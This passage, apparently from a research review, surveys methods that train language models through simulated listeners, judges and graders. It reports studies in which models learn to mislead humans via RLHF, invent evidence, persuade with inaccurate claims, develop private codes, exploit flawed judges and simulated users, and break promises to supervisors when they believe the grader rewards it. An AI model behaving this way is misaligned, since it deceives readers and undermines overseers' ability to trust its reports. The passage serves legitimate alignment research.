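This speaker had more opportunity to exploit its reader than LACIE's did, because PPO updated it 1,500 times, each time on 512 paragraphs it had written during training. The researchers saw some reward hacking, which they reduced with the constant in the reward. They also chose the final version of the model by its ECE with Claude rather than with the surrogate. This would have helped to exclude tricks that worked only on the surrogate.

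Even so, the published examples show little sign of steering. None of the 11 paragraphs from the trained model contains an invented memory or backstory like those LACIE's speakers produced. Several features of the method probably help prevent steering.

The reward is graded, so the speaker gets no bonus for pushing the reader's forecast past a cut-off. Pushing it too far lowers the reward, unlike in LACIE.

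Explicit percentages also limit the effect of tone. If a paragraph gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, a literal reader will assign it 75% whether the rest sounds modest or authoritative. Because the surrogate takes the figures at face value, the speaker has no reason to inflate them to offset a reader's skepticism.

The KL penalty keeps the speaker close to the plain style of the summaries but only weakly restrains the figures it gives. The log score keeps those figures accurate. Raising the reader's probability for the right answer from 50% to 75% adds 0.41 to the reward. The penalty cancels this gain only if the paragraph has become about 58 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and changing one number can make much less difference than that.

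The speaker can tell which question the reward will cover, because the prompt is a reworded version of it. For example, a request for a paragraph about the book with the apple barrel makes it obvious that the question is about the title. The speaker therefore has no direct reason to be careful about what it says of the plot, which nobody checks.

One paragraph from the BioASQ test addresses which gene is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease. The model gives the right gene, HEXA, a 70% chance and another gene, GAA, 30%. It adds that it believes GAA encodes an enzyme called beta-glucuronidase, which is false. The training reward would have been the same without this error. Such a detail could also steer readers by making the wrong gene seem like a more serious candidate, though here it looks like an ordinary mistake.

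The unchecked claims also include safe generalities in very confident wording. In one example, the model generates a hedged guess of "metalloids", then a confident claim that a word for such elements exists. This is true but useless to someone who asked for the word. Most of the published paragraphs end similarly, and a confident ending might make the whole text seem more reliable than it is. Neither the reward nor the human test would detect this, because both depend only on the top answer.

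Both the simulated and the human readers had to set aside what they already knew. This stops a reader's knowledge from hiding the speaker's faults, but real readers combine a text with other information. A reader who half-remembers *Treasure Island* might reasonably give a probability above 75% after reading the paragraph. But if her memory and the model's answer come from the same mistaken source, she will count the same evidence twice. A text calibrated for a reader with no prior knowledge may therefore not be calibrated for her.

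The trained model also writes "I believe", "I am fairly certain" and "I am confident", and the training doesn't determine what these phrases should mean. The surrogate learned its interpretation from Claude, and people may read the same words differently. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's statements are fairly unambiguous, and suggest that future models could adapt their phrases to particular groups of readers. That would let tone influence readers again and give the model more room to steer them.

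### Later methods for long texts

Few researchers have followed Band and colleagues in rewarding a speaker for a reader's forecasts. The overview *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists five methods that use a new training signal to improve the confidence that models state in words, and only Band and colleagues' method includes a reader. Most later work on long texts compares the speaker's stated confidence directly with a fact-check.

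*LoVeC* trains the speaker to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, using a log-based reward that compares the score with the sentence's factual accuracy. One version uses DPO, and another uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. In tests on biographies, Llama 3 8B reached a Brier score of 0.10 with GRPO and 0.09 with DPO, compared with 0.17 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

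Scoring and checking every sentence closes the gap left by checking one question per paragraph. But the reward doesn't involve a reader, so a sentence can sound completely certain and still have a score of 3, and a person who skims past the numbers would get no warning. The comparisons leave out linguistic calibration because confidence expressed in ordinary language is hard to evaluate automatically, so it is unclear which method would leave readers with more accurate beliefs.

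The model in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), also based on Llama, reasons about a topic, breaks its answer into claims and gives each a probability. Liu and Wang found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together led the model to give nearly every claim high confidence, because that was the easiest way to score well as its accuracy improved. They therefore train the two separately. They first use DPO to train the model to prefer corrected probabilities for the same claims. They then use GRPO to reward accurate claims, leaving the tokens that express confidence out of the update. Every claim subtracts 0.6 from the reward and a correct one adds 1, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right.

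The results are uneven. On a general set of factual prompts, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.14. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but ECE worsened from 0.12 to 0.19. This reward doesn't involve a reader either. Band and colleagues improved both accuracy and calibration with a single reward, so the finding about joint rewards is not a direct objection to their work.

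In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) kept a simulated reader but did not use it to reward the speaker. They built on linguistic calibration but objected that it requires fine-tuning three models and that PPO can be unstable. In their system, a model writes guidance based on a retrieved document, and a simulated user uses that guidance to answer a question. The researchers sample ten of the user's answers and train a separate forecaster to predict how many will be right. The system then shows this forecast alongside the guidance.

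The model that writes the guidance isn't trained on the user's reactions, so it has no incentive to steer the user. The forecaster influences what the user reads, because it picks the document that seems most likely to lead to a correct decision. On HotpotQA, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11, compared with 0.25 when a language model ranked the documents by relevance. The drawback is that the wording of the guidance doesn't improve and can contradict the number next to it.

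Yeh and colleagues' editing method also uses simulated readers without rewarding a speaker. The readers are three language models that each rate a response three times. The researchers tested the method on short answers, and it worked best when confidence was estimated from the agreement among 20 sampled responses, much as in summary distillation. However, the same three models rated the hedging phrases and judged the edited responses, so the measured improvement partly reflects how consistent the models are with themselves.

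A reward from outside long-form text does keep the listener. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model that can read images to predict which of two pictures people prefer. A frozen listener reads the model's reasoning without its final answer and assigns a probability $p$ to the correct picture. The speaker earns half a point for choosing correctly, plus

$$0.5 \times \max(0,\; p-0.5)$$

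This reward depends on a checked answer, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose the speaker's choice is 60% likely to be right. The listener's part of the reward averages 0.03 if the speaker's reasoning leaves the listener 60% confident in that choice, and 0.15 if it leaves the listener certain. The stated purpose is to make explanations convincing to an independent judge, and the average reward keeps rising with the listener's confidence as long as the speaker is right more often than not.

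## Training studies that compare approval with other reward targets

LACIE and linguistic calibration both reward a speaker for a listener's response and check that response against an answer key. Researchers have also based rewards on people's approval, changes in their opinions, approval after the consequences appear, the distance between a listener's belief and the truth, and the probability that the speaker itself states. Each target rewards different changes to a text, so each could encourage a different kind of steering.

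### Approval on reading

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

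In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. These tests stood in for human reviewers, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators judged to be right.

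| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The two false positive rates rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which are given in the paper's abstract as percentages. In relative terms, both rose by about 60%. The models' actual correctness barely changed.

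After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more believable made-up evidence, such as invented statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

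Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for true correctness, either choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the approval rewards, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward depended on the answer chosen, not the argument, and the unconvincing arguments often left evaluators unsure. As with LACIE's correctness-only baseline, the reward gave the speaker no incentive to help people recognize a right answer.

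Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code behind these results and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They discuss problems in all three settings. They reran one setting with corrections and found no evidence for the original claims.

The inputs that Wen and colleagues list for the first reward model include the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

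Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Whatever the cause, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the 24-point increase is poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and the bugs may also have affected the comparison with true correctness.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the evaluator's top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements, which a fact-check of each sentence would miss).

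### Change in opinion

A reader can approve of an answer without changing her mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) selected replies for their effect on opinion rather than for approval. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation.

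The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will move someone towards the assigned position. At each turn, the speaker wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This favors replies that move the listener, whether or not they are true, but it doesn't change the speaker.

With two open Llama models, selection for persuasion raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had almost no effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.89 points, so training on persuasive examples did not always reduce accuracy.

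The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had changed its post-training, so this comparison doesn't show which reward, if any, caused the differences.

False claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion, not the reason it works. Models were most persuasive when prompted to provide facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Selection by the reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive.

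This matters for rewards that check only the main answer. If supporting details persuade people, a speaker has a reason to add more of them, and neither LACIE nor linguistic calibration directly penalizes false ones. However, the experiment used political opinions, which have no answer key, so it can't show how much checking the main claim would have limited the effect.

### Approval after a simulated outcome

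Immediate approval partly reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the speaker can influence that expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing evaluators an outcome before asking for their judgment.

The main task was a shopping conversation. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, chose a product or declined to buy, and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary training, it judged them immediately, but in RLHS it first saw a simulation of what followed, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.

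The researchers also measured the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions meet the requirement and cost $1,000 and $1,500, buying the more expensive one scores 0.67.

| Test | Measure | Immediate approval | After an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
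| Simulated customers, Llama 2 7B with PPO | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| | True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People, Llama 3 8B with DPO | Satisfaction before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| | Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| | True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| | Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate approval falsely said that two of the products had it, while the RLHS assistant correctly said that none did.

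The human study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Before learning the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, so their satisfaction gave almost no indication of which one had misled them. For the assistant trained on immediate approval, satisfaction had no significant correlation with utility.

The benefit also carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the RLHS version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests. The original model scored 0.44, and the version trained on immediate approval scored 0.43.

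In RLHS, a model generates the outcomes used in training and a simulated customer decides which conversation was better, so the reward is still approval, but better informed. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator doesn't give the assistant a reason to lie, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant wrote. Using the small assistant model itself as the simulator still gave a positive utility of 0.12.

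Consequences that appear after the simulation ends can still escape the reward. If evaluators see $N$ steps of the future, the error in comparing two assistants' utilities is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in a single step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation might work for a question about a television's resolution but not for career advice.

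Some harm may never appear in the outcome. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. An assistant that talked a customer out of a good purchase could therefore keep her approval.

### Distance between belief and truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured the listener's beliefs directly. In their main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighborhood. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each of these five features.

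The measure, called belief misalignment, compares the buyer's distance from the truth before and after the conversation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i-b_i^{\text{after}}| - \sum_i |\phi_i-b_i^{\text{before}}|\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the house has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $b_i$ is the probability the buyer assigns to the house having that feature, and $n$ is the number of messages from the seller. A positive score means the buyer's beliefs have moved away from the truth.

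Suppose the buyer starts at 50% on every feature, so the total distance is 2.5. The seller sends two messages saying that the house is large, has a garage and is in a quiet area. If the buyer now assigns each of these claims a 90% probability, the distance is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9. The score is (2.9 − 2.5)/2 = 0.2.

The researchers model a naive buyer who assumes each statement is very likely to be true and draws no conclusions from what the seller omits. A seller who mentions only the garage and the basement would reduce her distance to 1.7 and get a good score of −0.4, although she still wouldn't know about the noise. Revealing all five features would reduce the distance to 0.5, so the measure does favor full disclosure. But the seller doesn't have to overcome skepticism, and its training doesn't include a wary buyer's reactions to what it leaves out.

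Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,700 dialogues and tested it on about 2,400 others. They compared PPO with other methods, including KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a lower misalignment score is better.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
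| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, belief misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, belief misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The advertised 77.6% reduction is a fall from 0.49 to 0.11 in a rescaled measure of belief, not in the number of lies. Compared with the base model from which training started, the reduction is 74%.

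The task reward also fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Greater honesty may not have caused the drop, because KTO training for the task reward alone also gave 0.40. Training the model to imitate filtered dialogues halved misalignment relative to the instruction-tuned model with almost no loss of task reward, so a belief-based reward isn't the only way to make this seller more honest.

Ordinary instruction tuning didn't reliably help. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in a task where a nutritionist advises a patient. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that tuned models become more deceptive when deception helps them achieve their goal.

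Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues for deception, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with four other measures (0.58 to 0.74). But a model estimated the beliefs for both training and testing, and Abdulhai and colleagues report no conversations between people and the trained seller. Speakers can learn to exploit simulated listeners, so part of the improvement might not extend to people. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures can miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

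This reward would be risky for a speaker that doesn't know the truth. If a feature has probability $p$ of being present and the listener believes in it with probability $b$, the expected distance is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)b = p+b(1-2p)$$

At $p = 0.7$, this is 0.42 if the listener is 70% confident and 0.30 if she is certain. The measure isn't a proper scoring rule, so it would reward overconfidence. The problem doesn't arise in the house task because the seller knows every feature for certain.

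Dividing by the number of messages creates another loophole, because a seller could reduce its penalty by prolonging the conversation. A seller that has increased the buyer's distance by 0.4 scores 0.2 after two messages and 0.05 after eight.

### The speaker's own stated probability

A trainer can leave the listener out of the reward and score the speaker's stated confidence instead. ConfTuner, Li and colleagues' method, does this with a Brier score, so the speaker gets the best expected score by writing "70%" for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, however readers react to it.

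This removes any gain from moving the reader. If the model is 70% confident and the skeptical reader moves only halfway from 50% to the stated figure, a reward on her belief favors writing "90%", which brings her to 70%. ConfTuner's "70%" is honest but leaves her at 60%, a less accurate belief.

The method also does not constrain the text around the number. "I remember the opening ceremony. Confidence: 70%" earns the same score as "Confidence: 70%" alone. If another part of training rewards approval, that reward can shape the tone, and the confidence score will not counteract it.

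Li and colleagues tested whether the improvement carried over to ordinary wording. They asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in words and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence those words conveyed. Average ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.15, and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on one of the five datasets. No people read the answers, so the test doesn't show what human readers would have believed.

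They also trained the Llama model to estimate confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Its estimates had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. Only the Llama model was trained, so the training can't make GPT-4o's answers more persuasive, but a reader would still see those answers alongside the confidence estimates.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method, RLMF, that mainly rewards a model when the confidence it states for each sentence matches how consistently it gives the same information across several samples. If a model names Alfred Deakin as Australia's first prime minister in every sample, this part of the reward is highest when it states 100% confidence, even though the answer is wrong. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness and calibration against the truth.

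RLMF also asks the model to predict how well its stated confidence matches its consistency. If $F$ is the share of sentences that match within a set tolerance and $\hat F$ is the model's prediction, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

$$Z = 1-(\hat F-F)^2$$

For responses with an above-average match, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$. If three of four sentences match, $F$ is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 then gives a multiplier of 1.96, compared with 1.75 for a prediction of 0.25. This modestly favors responses that the model judges accurately.

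The researchers trained on 2,000 questions and tested on ten datasets. They measured how well stated confidence matched consistency on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Version | Match with own consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | Same rewards without self-assessment | 0.51 | 0.59 |
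| | RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 |

A better match didn't always give a better indication of whether an answer was true. Llama's Brier score (lower is better), which the researchers calculated from the model's consistency, was 0.26 with RLMF and 0.20 without the self-assessment step. Qwen's score was better with RLMF, at 0.19 compared with 0.26 without the step.

A separate model then turns the numbers into hedges, so developers can adapt the wording to different audiences without repeating the training. Human raters preferred the results to those of an earlier method in about 96% of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The raters didn't report how confident the hedges made them, so a natural-sounding hedge could still leave a reader with the wrong belief.

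### What the comparison can show

| Study | What the main reward depends on | Listener's response counts | Truth counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted approval, or two simple tests | Yes, through a stand-in | Only in the simple tests |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in opinion | Yes | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Approval after an outcome | Yes | Through the simulated outcome |
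| Abdulhai and colleagues | Distance between belief and truth | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Stated percentage | No | Yes |
| RLMF | Match with the model's own consistency | No | Only in smaller parts of the reward |

No two of these studies share both a task and a model, and their results can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures, such as a false positive rate, a shopper's utility or a distance between beliefs. The closest to a direct comparison between methods is Li and colleagues' retraining of LACIE, but that comparison focused on stated confidence, which favored ConfTuner.

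Comparisons within a study are better evidence. Liang and colleagues kept the task and the model the same and changed only when the customer gave approval. That change alone turned utility from negative to positive. With KTO, Abdulhai and colleagues changed the target from task reward to belief misalignment, and misalignment fell from 0.44 to 0.28. A reward that depends more on the facts seems to reduce the pressure to create false beliefs. Wen and colleagues' comparison also supports this, although the bugs make it less reliable.

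None of these comparisons isolates the manipulation that could remain under an outcome-anchored reward, such as a false memory that leads someone to a true answer. To test for it, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same questions, one with each type of reward, then ask people what they believe after reading the answers and check every supporting detail for accuracy.

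## Experiments on speakers that exploit simulated listeners

When a trainer computes the reward through a simulated listener, the speaker earns it by changing a neural network's output. It can do this by giving information in words people also understand, or by finding wording that affects only that network because of some accident of the network's training.

Suppose a speaker finds that one meaningless phrase always leaves its listener 70% confident and another always leaves it 95% confident. If the speaker attaches each phrase to answers that are right that often, the listener is perfectly calibrated, and the log score is as high as if the speaker had written the percentages. But a person who reads the same phrases learns nothing from them. Checking the listener's beliefs against the answer key can't reveal the problem, because those beliefs are accurate.

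### A private code in a reference game

Wang, White and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in a simple game in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. The speaker, a small neural network, is shown three images of colored shapes and told which is the target. It writes a short description, and a listener network gives each image a probability of being the target. If the target is a red circle and the other images show a red square and a blue circle, "red circle" identifies the target, but "red shape" also fits the square. The speaker's reward is the listener's log score, as in linguistic calibration, and the researchers know the true target in every game.

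The researchers first trained listeners on accurate descriptions and then trained speakers against a frozen listener. The vocabulary had 15 tokens in one version and the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2 in the other. They tested the speakers on new games, both with the training listener and with a new listener that had learned the same descriptions from different examples. A listener that guessed would be right 33% of the time.

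| Vocabulary | Success with the training listener | Success with a new listener | Speaker's tokens that belong to the game's ordinary vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

The speaker with the large vocabulary was the better one when tested with its training listener. It also succeeded on new games, so it had not just memorized the training ones, but it had learned a code that only that listener could interpret. Changing the listener lowered success by ten points even with a vocabulary of 15 ordinary words.

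Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the listener's overconfidence about unfamiliar text. The listener assigned high probability to particular images when given nonsense, and the speaker learned which nonsense pointed to which image. If the listener had given each image a probability of one third, nonsense would have earned the speaker no reward.

Their remedy was to average the probabilities of up to 30 listeners, each trained on different data. Suppose a nonsense phrase makes ten of 30 listeners 99% sure of the target, while the other 20 are just as sure of a wrong answer and give the target a probability of 0.5%. The average probability on the target is about 33%, for a log score of −1.10. An ordinary description that leaves every listener 92% sure of the target scores −0.08. With a single listener, a nonsense phrase that happened to work could have scored −0.01 and beaten the ordinary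 description.

As the number of listeners grew, the gap between training listeners and new ones narrowed. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the game's ordinary vocabulary, which is far more than 1% but still less than half. The researchers also tried dropout, a substitute that takes less compute and runs one listener many times with random parts switched off. It did not help, because the listener's predictions on nonsense messages stayed confident.

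The speakers therefore exploited their listeners even though the labels in every game were true. But these speakers learned to write from scratch, while a language model starts out fluent, and a KL penalty like the one in linguistic calibration helps keep it fluent. LACIE trained with a single listener and still reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted, so its speaker had not learned only a private code. A fluent speaker is more likely to find ordinary-looking sentences that move the listener further than they would move a person, and these are harder to notice than nonsense.

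### Overfitting to a simulated customer

Language models can also adapt too closely to a simulated partner. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained agents to carry out customers' requests, such as booking a business trip within company rules. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. The reward came from a program that compared the final state of a database with the correct one, and did not include the customer's opinion.

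In one experiment, the researchers varied only the simulated customer's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. The agent that trained with a predictable, low-temperature customer learned faster and earned more reward. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, this agent's success rose at first and later declined, with a sharp drop in retail tasks after 600 to 700 training steps. Its success did not decline with the original DeepSeek customer. The agent that trained with a more varied customer earned less reward during training, but its success with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook that of the first agent.

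Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and conclude that the agent had learned to exploit the first customer's predictable replies. The results could also mean that the agent simply had too little practice with other ways of speaking. In either case, the training reward rose while performance with a different customer fell, even though every outcome was checked. The same DeepSeek model played the customer in training and in the test that produced their main result, a success rate of 79.5%.

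Switching a speaker from one simulated listener to another is also a smaller change than switching it to people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly than the people, gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more highly than people did. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that simulated users tend to revert to the polite, cooperative manner of an assistant.

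*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) adds that some simulated listeners agree with the speaker's mistakes, and that training can exploit this agreement. Training with a listener that rarely pushes back also does little to reward the speaker for supporting its claims with evidence that would convince a skeptic.

### Flaws in automated judges

A language model that grades answers is another kind of simulated reader. Earlier work showed that some of these judges mark certain empty responses as correct, even when given the right answer for comparison. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these flaws a model would exploit during training. They planted examples of such responses in a small model's fine-tuning data, then trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate checker recorded which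 answers were actually correct but did not affect the reward.

The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard problems. It seldom earned a reward honestly on those problems, so a wrongly accepted response stood out from the others in its group, and GRPO reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have on easy problems.

In all 12 runs, the researchers could have predicted which flaw the model would exploit first. It was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced that kind of response before training, and how often the judge accepted it. For example, a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time matters more at first than one it accepts 90% of the time if the model produces the first flaw twice as often.

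The judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.98 in all three runs on hard problems, and a judge with an accuracy of 0.93 in only one of three. A surrogate reader that closely imitates people on ordinary text could likewise have a flaw that shows up only in training.

In control runs without the planted examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps, and the original model had produced responses of this kind only 19 times in about 175,000. The experiment therefore shows which flaws a model finds once it already tends to produce such responses, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would find them without planted examples.

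An outcome-anchored reward would have removed the model's gain in these runs, which came from the judge accepting wrong answers. The private code in the reference game would still have been rewarded, because the listener arrived at the right belief.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Even with a flawless listener, a speaker might learn to satisfy whatever is grading it rather than to inform its readers. The two aims produce the same text as long as the grader rewards informative answers. They lead to different text only when the grader is absent or rewards something else.

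In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated what a model believes its grader rewards from what it believes company leaders want. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, and the other's reversed the two preferences. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task, and the researchers counted how often it broke the promise.

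They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
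| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was very honest when it thought honesty earned the reward, so an ordinary honesty test could have given a reassuring result.

The researchers also examined a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On a question of coding style, the grader's influence was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. A speaker that learns to exploit its listener might therefore become more sensitive to graders in general, but this is uncertain because a second model trained to cheat changed far less.

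None of these models learned from a simulated listener, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, a speaker trained on listeners' beliefs could learn the same behavior. It might convey its confidence accurately on trivia questions, which resemble its training, and write differently for people whose beliefs nobody will score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a perfect grader would not rule this out.

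### Training with several listeners

Zeng and colleagues call a higher temperature only a first step and suggest using different models as simulators, along with varied personas and interruptions. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested different models as listeners in a related setting. The speaker writes out its reasoning on a problem. The researchers cut this off a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and three listener models continue from each point. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, up to a maximum of nine.

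The purpose is to make the written reasoning reflect how the model reaches its answer. To test this, the researchers add a hint to the question and, in the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, count how often the model's explanation mentions it. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on two sets of reasoning problems.

| Listeners during training | BIG-Bench Extra Hard: accuracy | Mentions the hint | ZebraLogicBench: accuracy | Mentions the hint |
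|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 56.7% | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Three different models | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% |
| Three copies of the speaker's original model | 33.6% | 57.3% | 35.4% | 68.0% |
| One model, chosen at random | 29.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

The three copies ran at a higher temperature, so their answers varied, but they preserved only about a quarter of the improvement in mentioning hints, which made randomness a weak substitute for different models here. With one random listener, the gains in accuracy disappeared, as did most of the gains in mentioning hints. All these differences are small, and the first set has only 120 questions, so a two-point gap there is two or three questions.

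The listeners' reward depends on agreement, not truth. When the researchers trained Qwen3 on agreement alone, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points. They recovered the loss by separately fine-tuning the speaker on correct final answers, which worked better than combining agreement and correctness in one reward. Only models read the reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would find it easier to follow.

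In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, a small Llama model trained to persuade one larger Llama model also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models, so its gains did not depend only on the quirks of a single listener. But models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses, and a manipulative technique that works on people could transfer between models as easily as a good argument.

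Averaging works best when the listeners agree about ordinary text and disagree about nonsense, as in the reference game. But human readers also disagree about ordinary phrases such as "fairly sure". A realistic mixture of listeners would make a private code less useful but also force the speaker into the compromise described earlier, in which no group of readers is calibrated.

### A verifier trained against a misleading speaker

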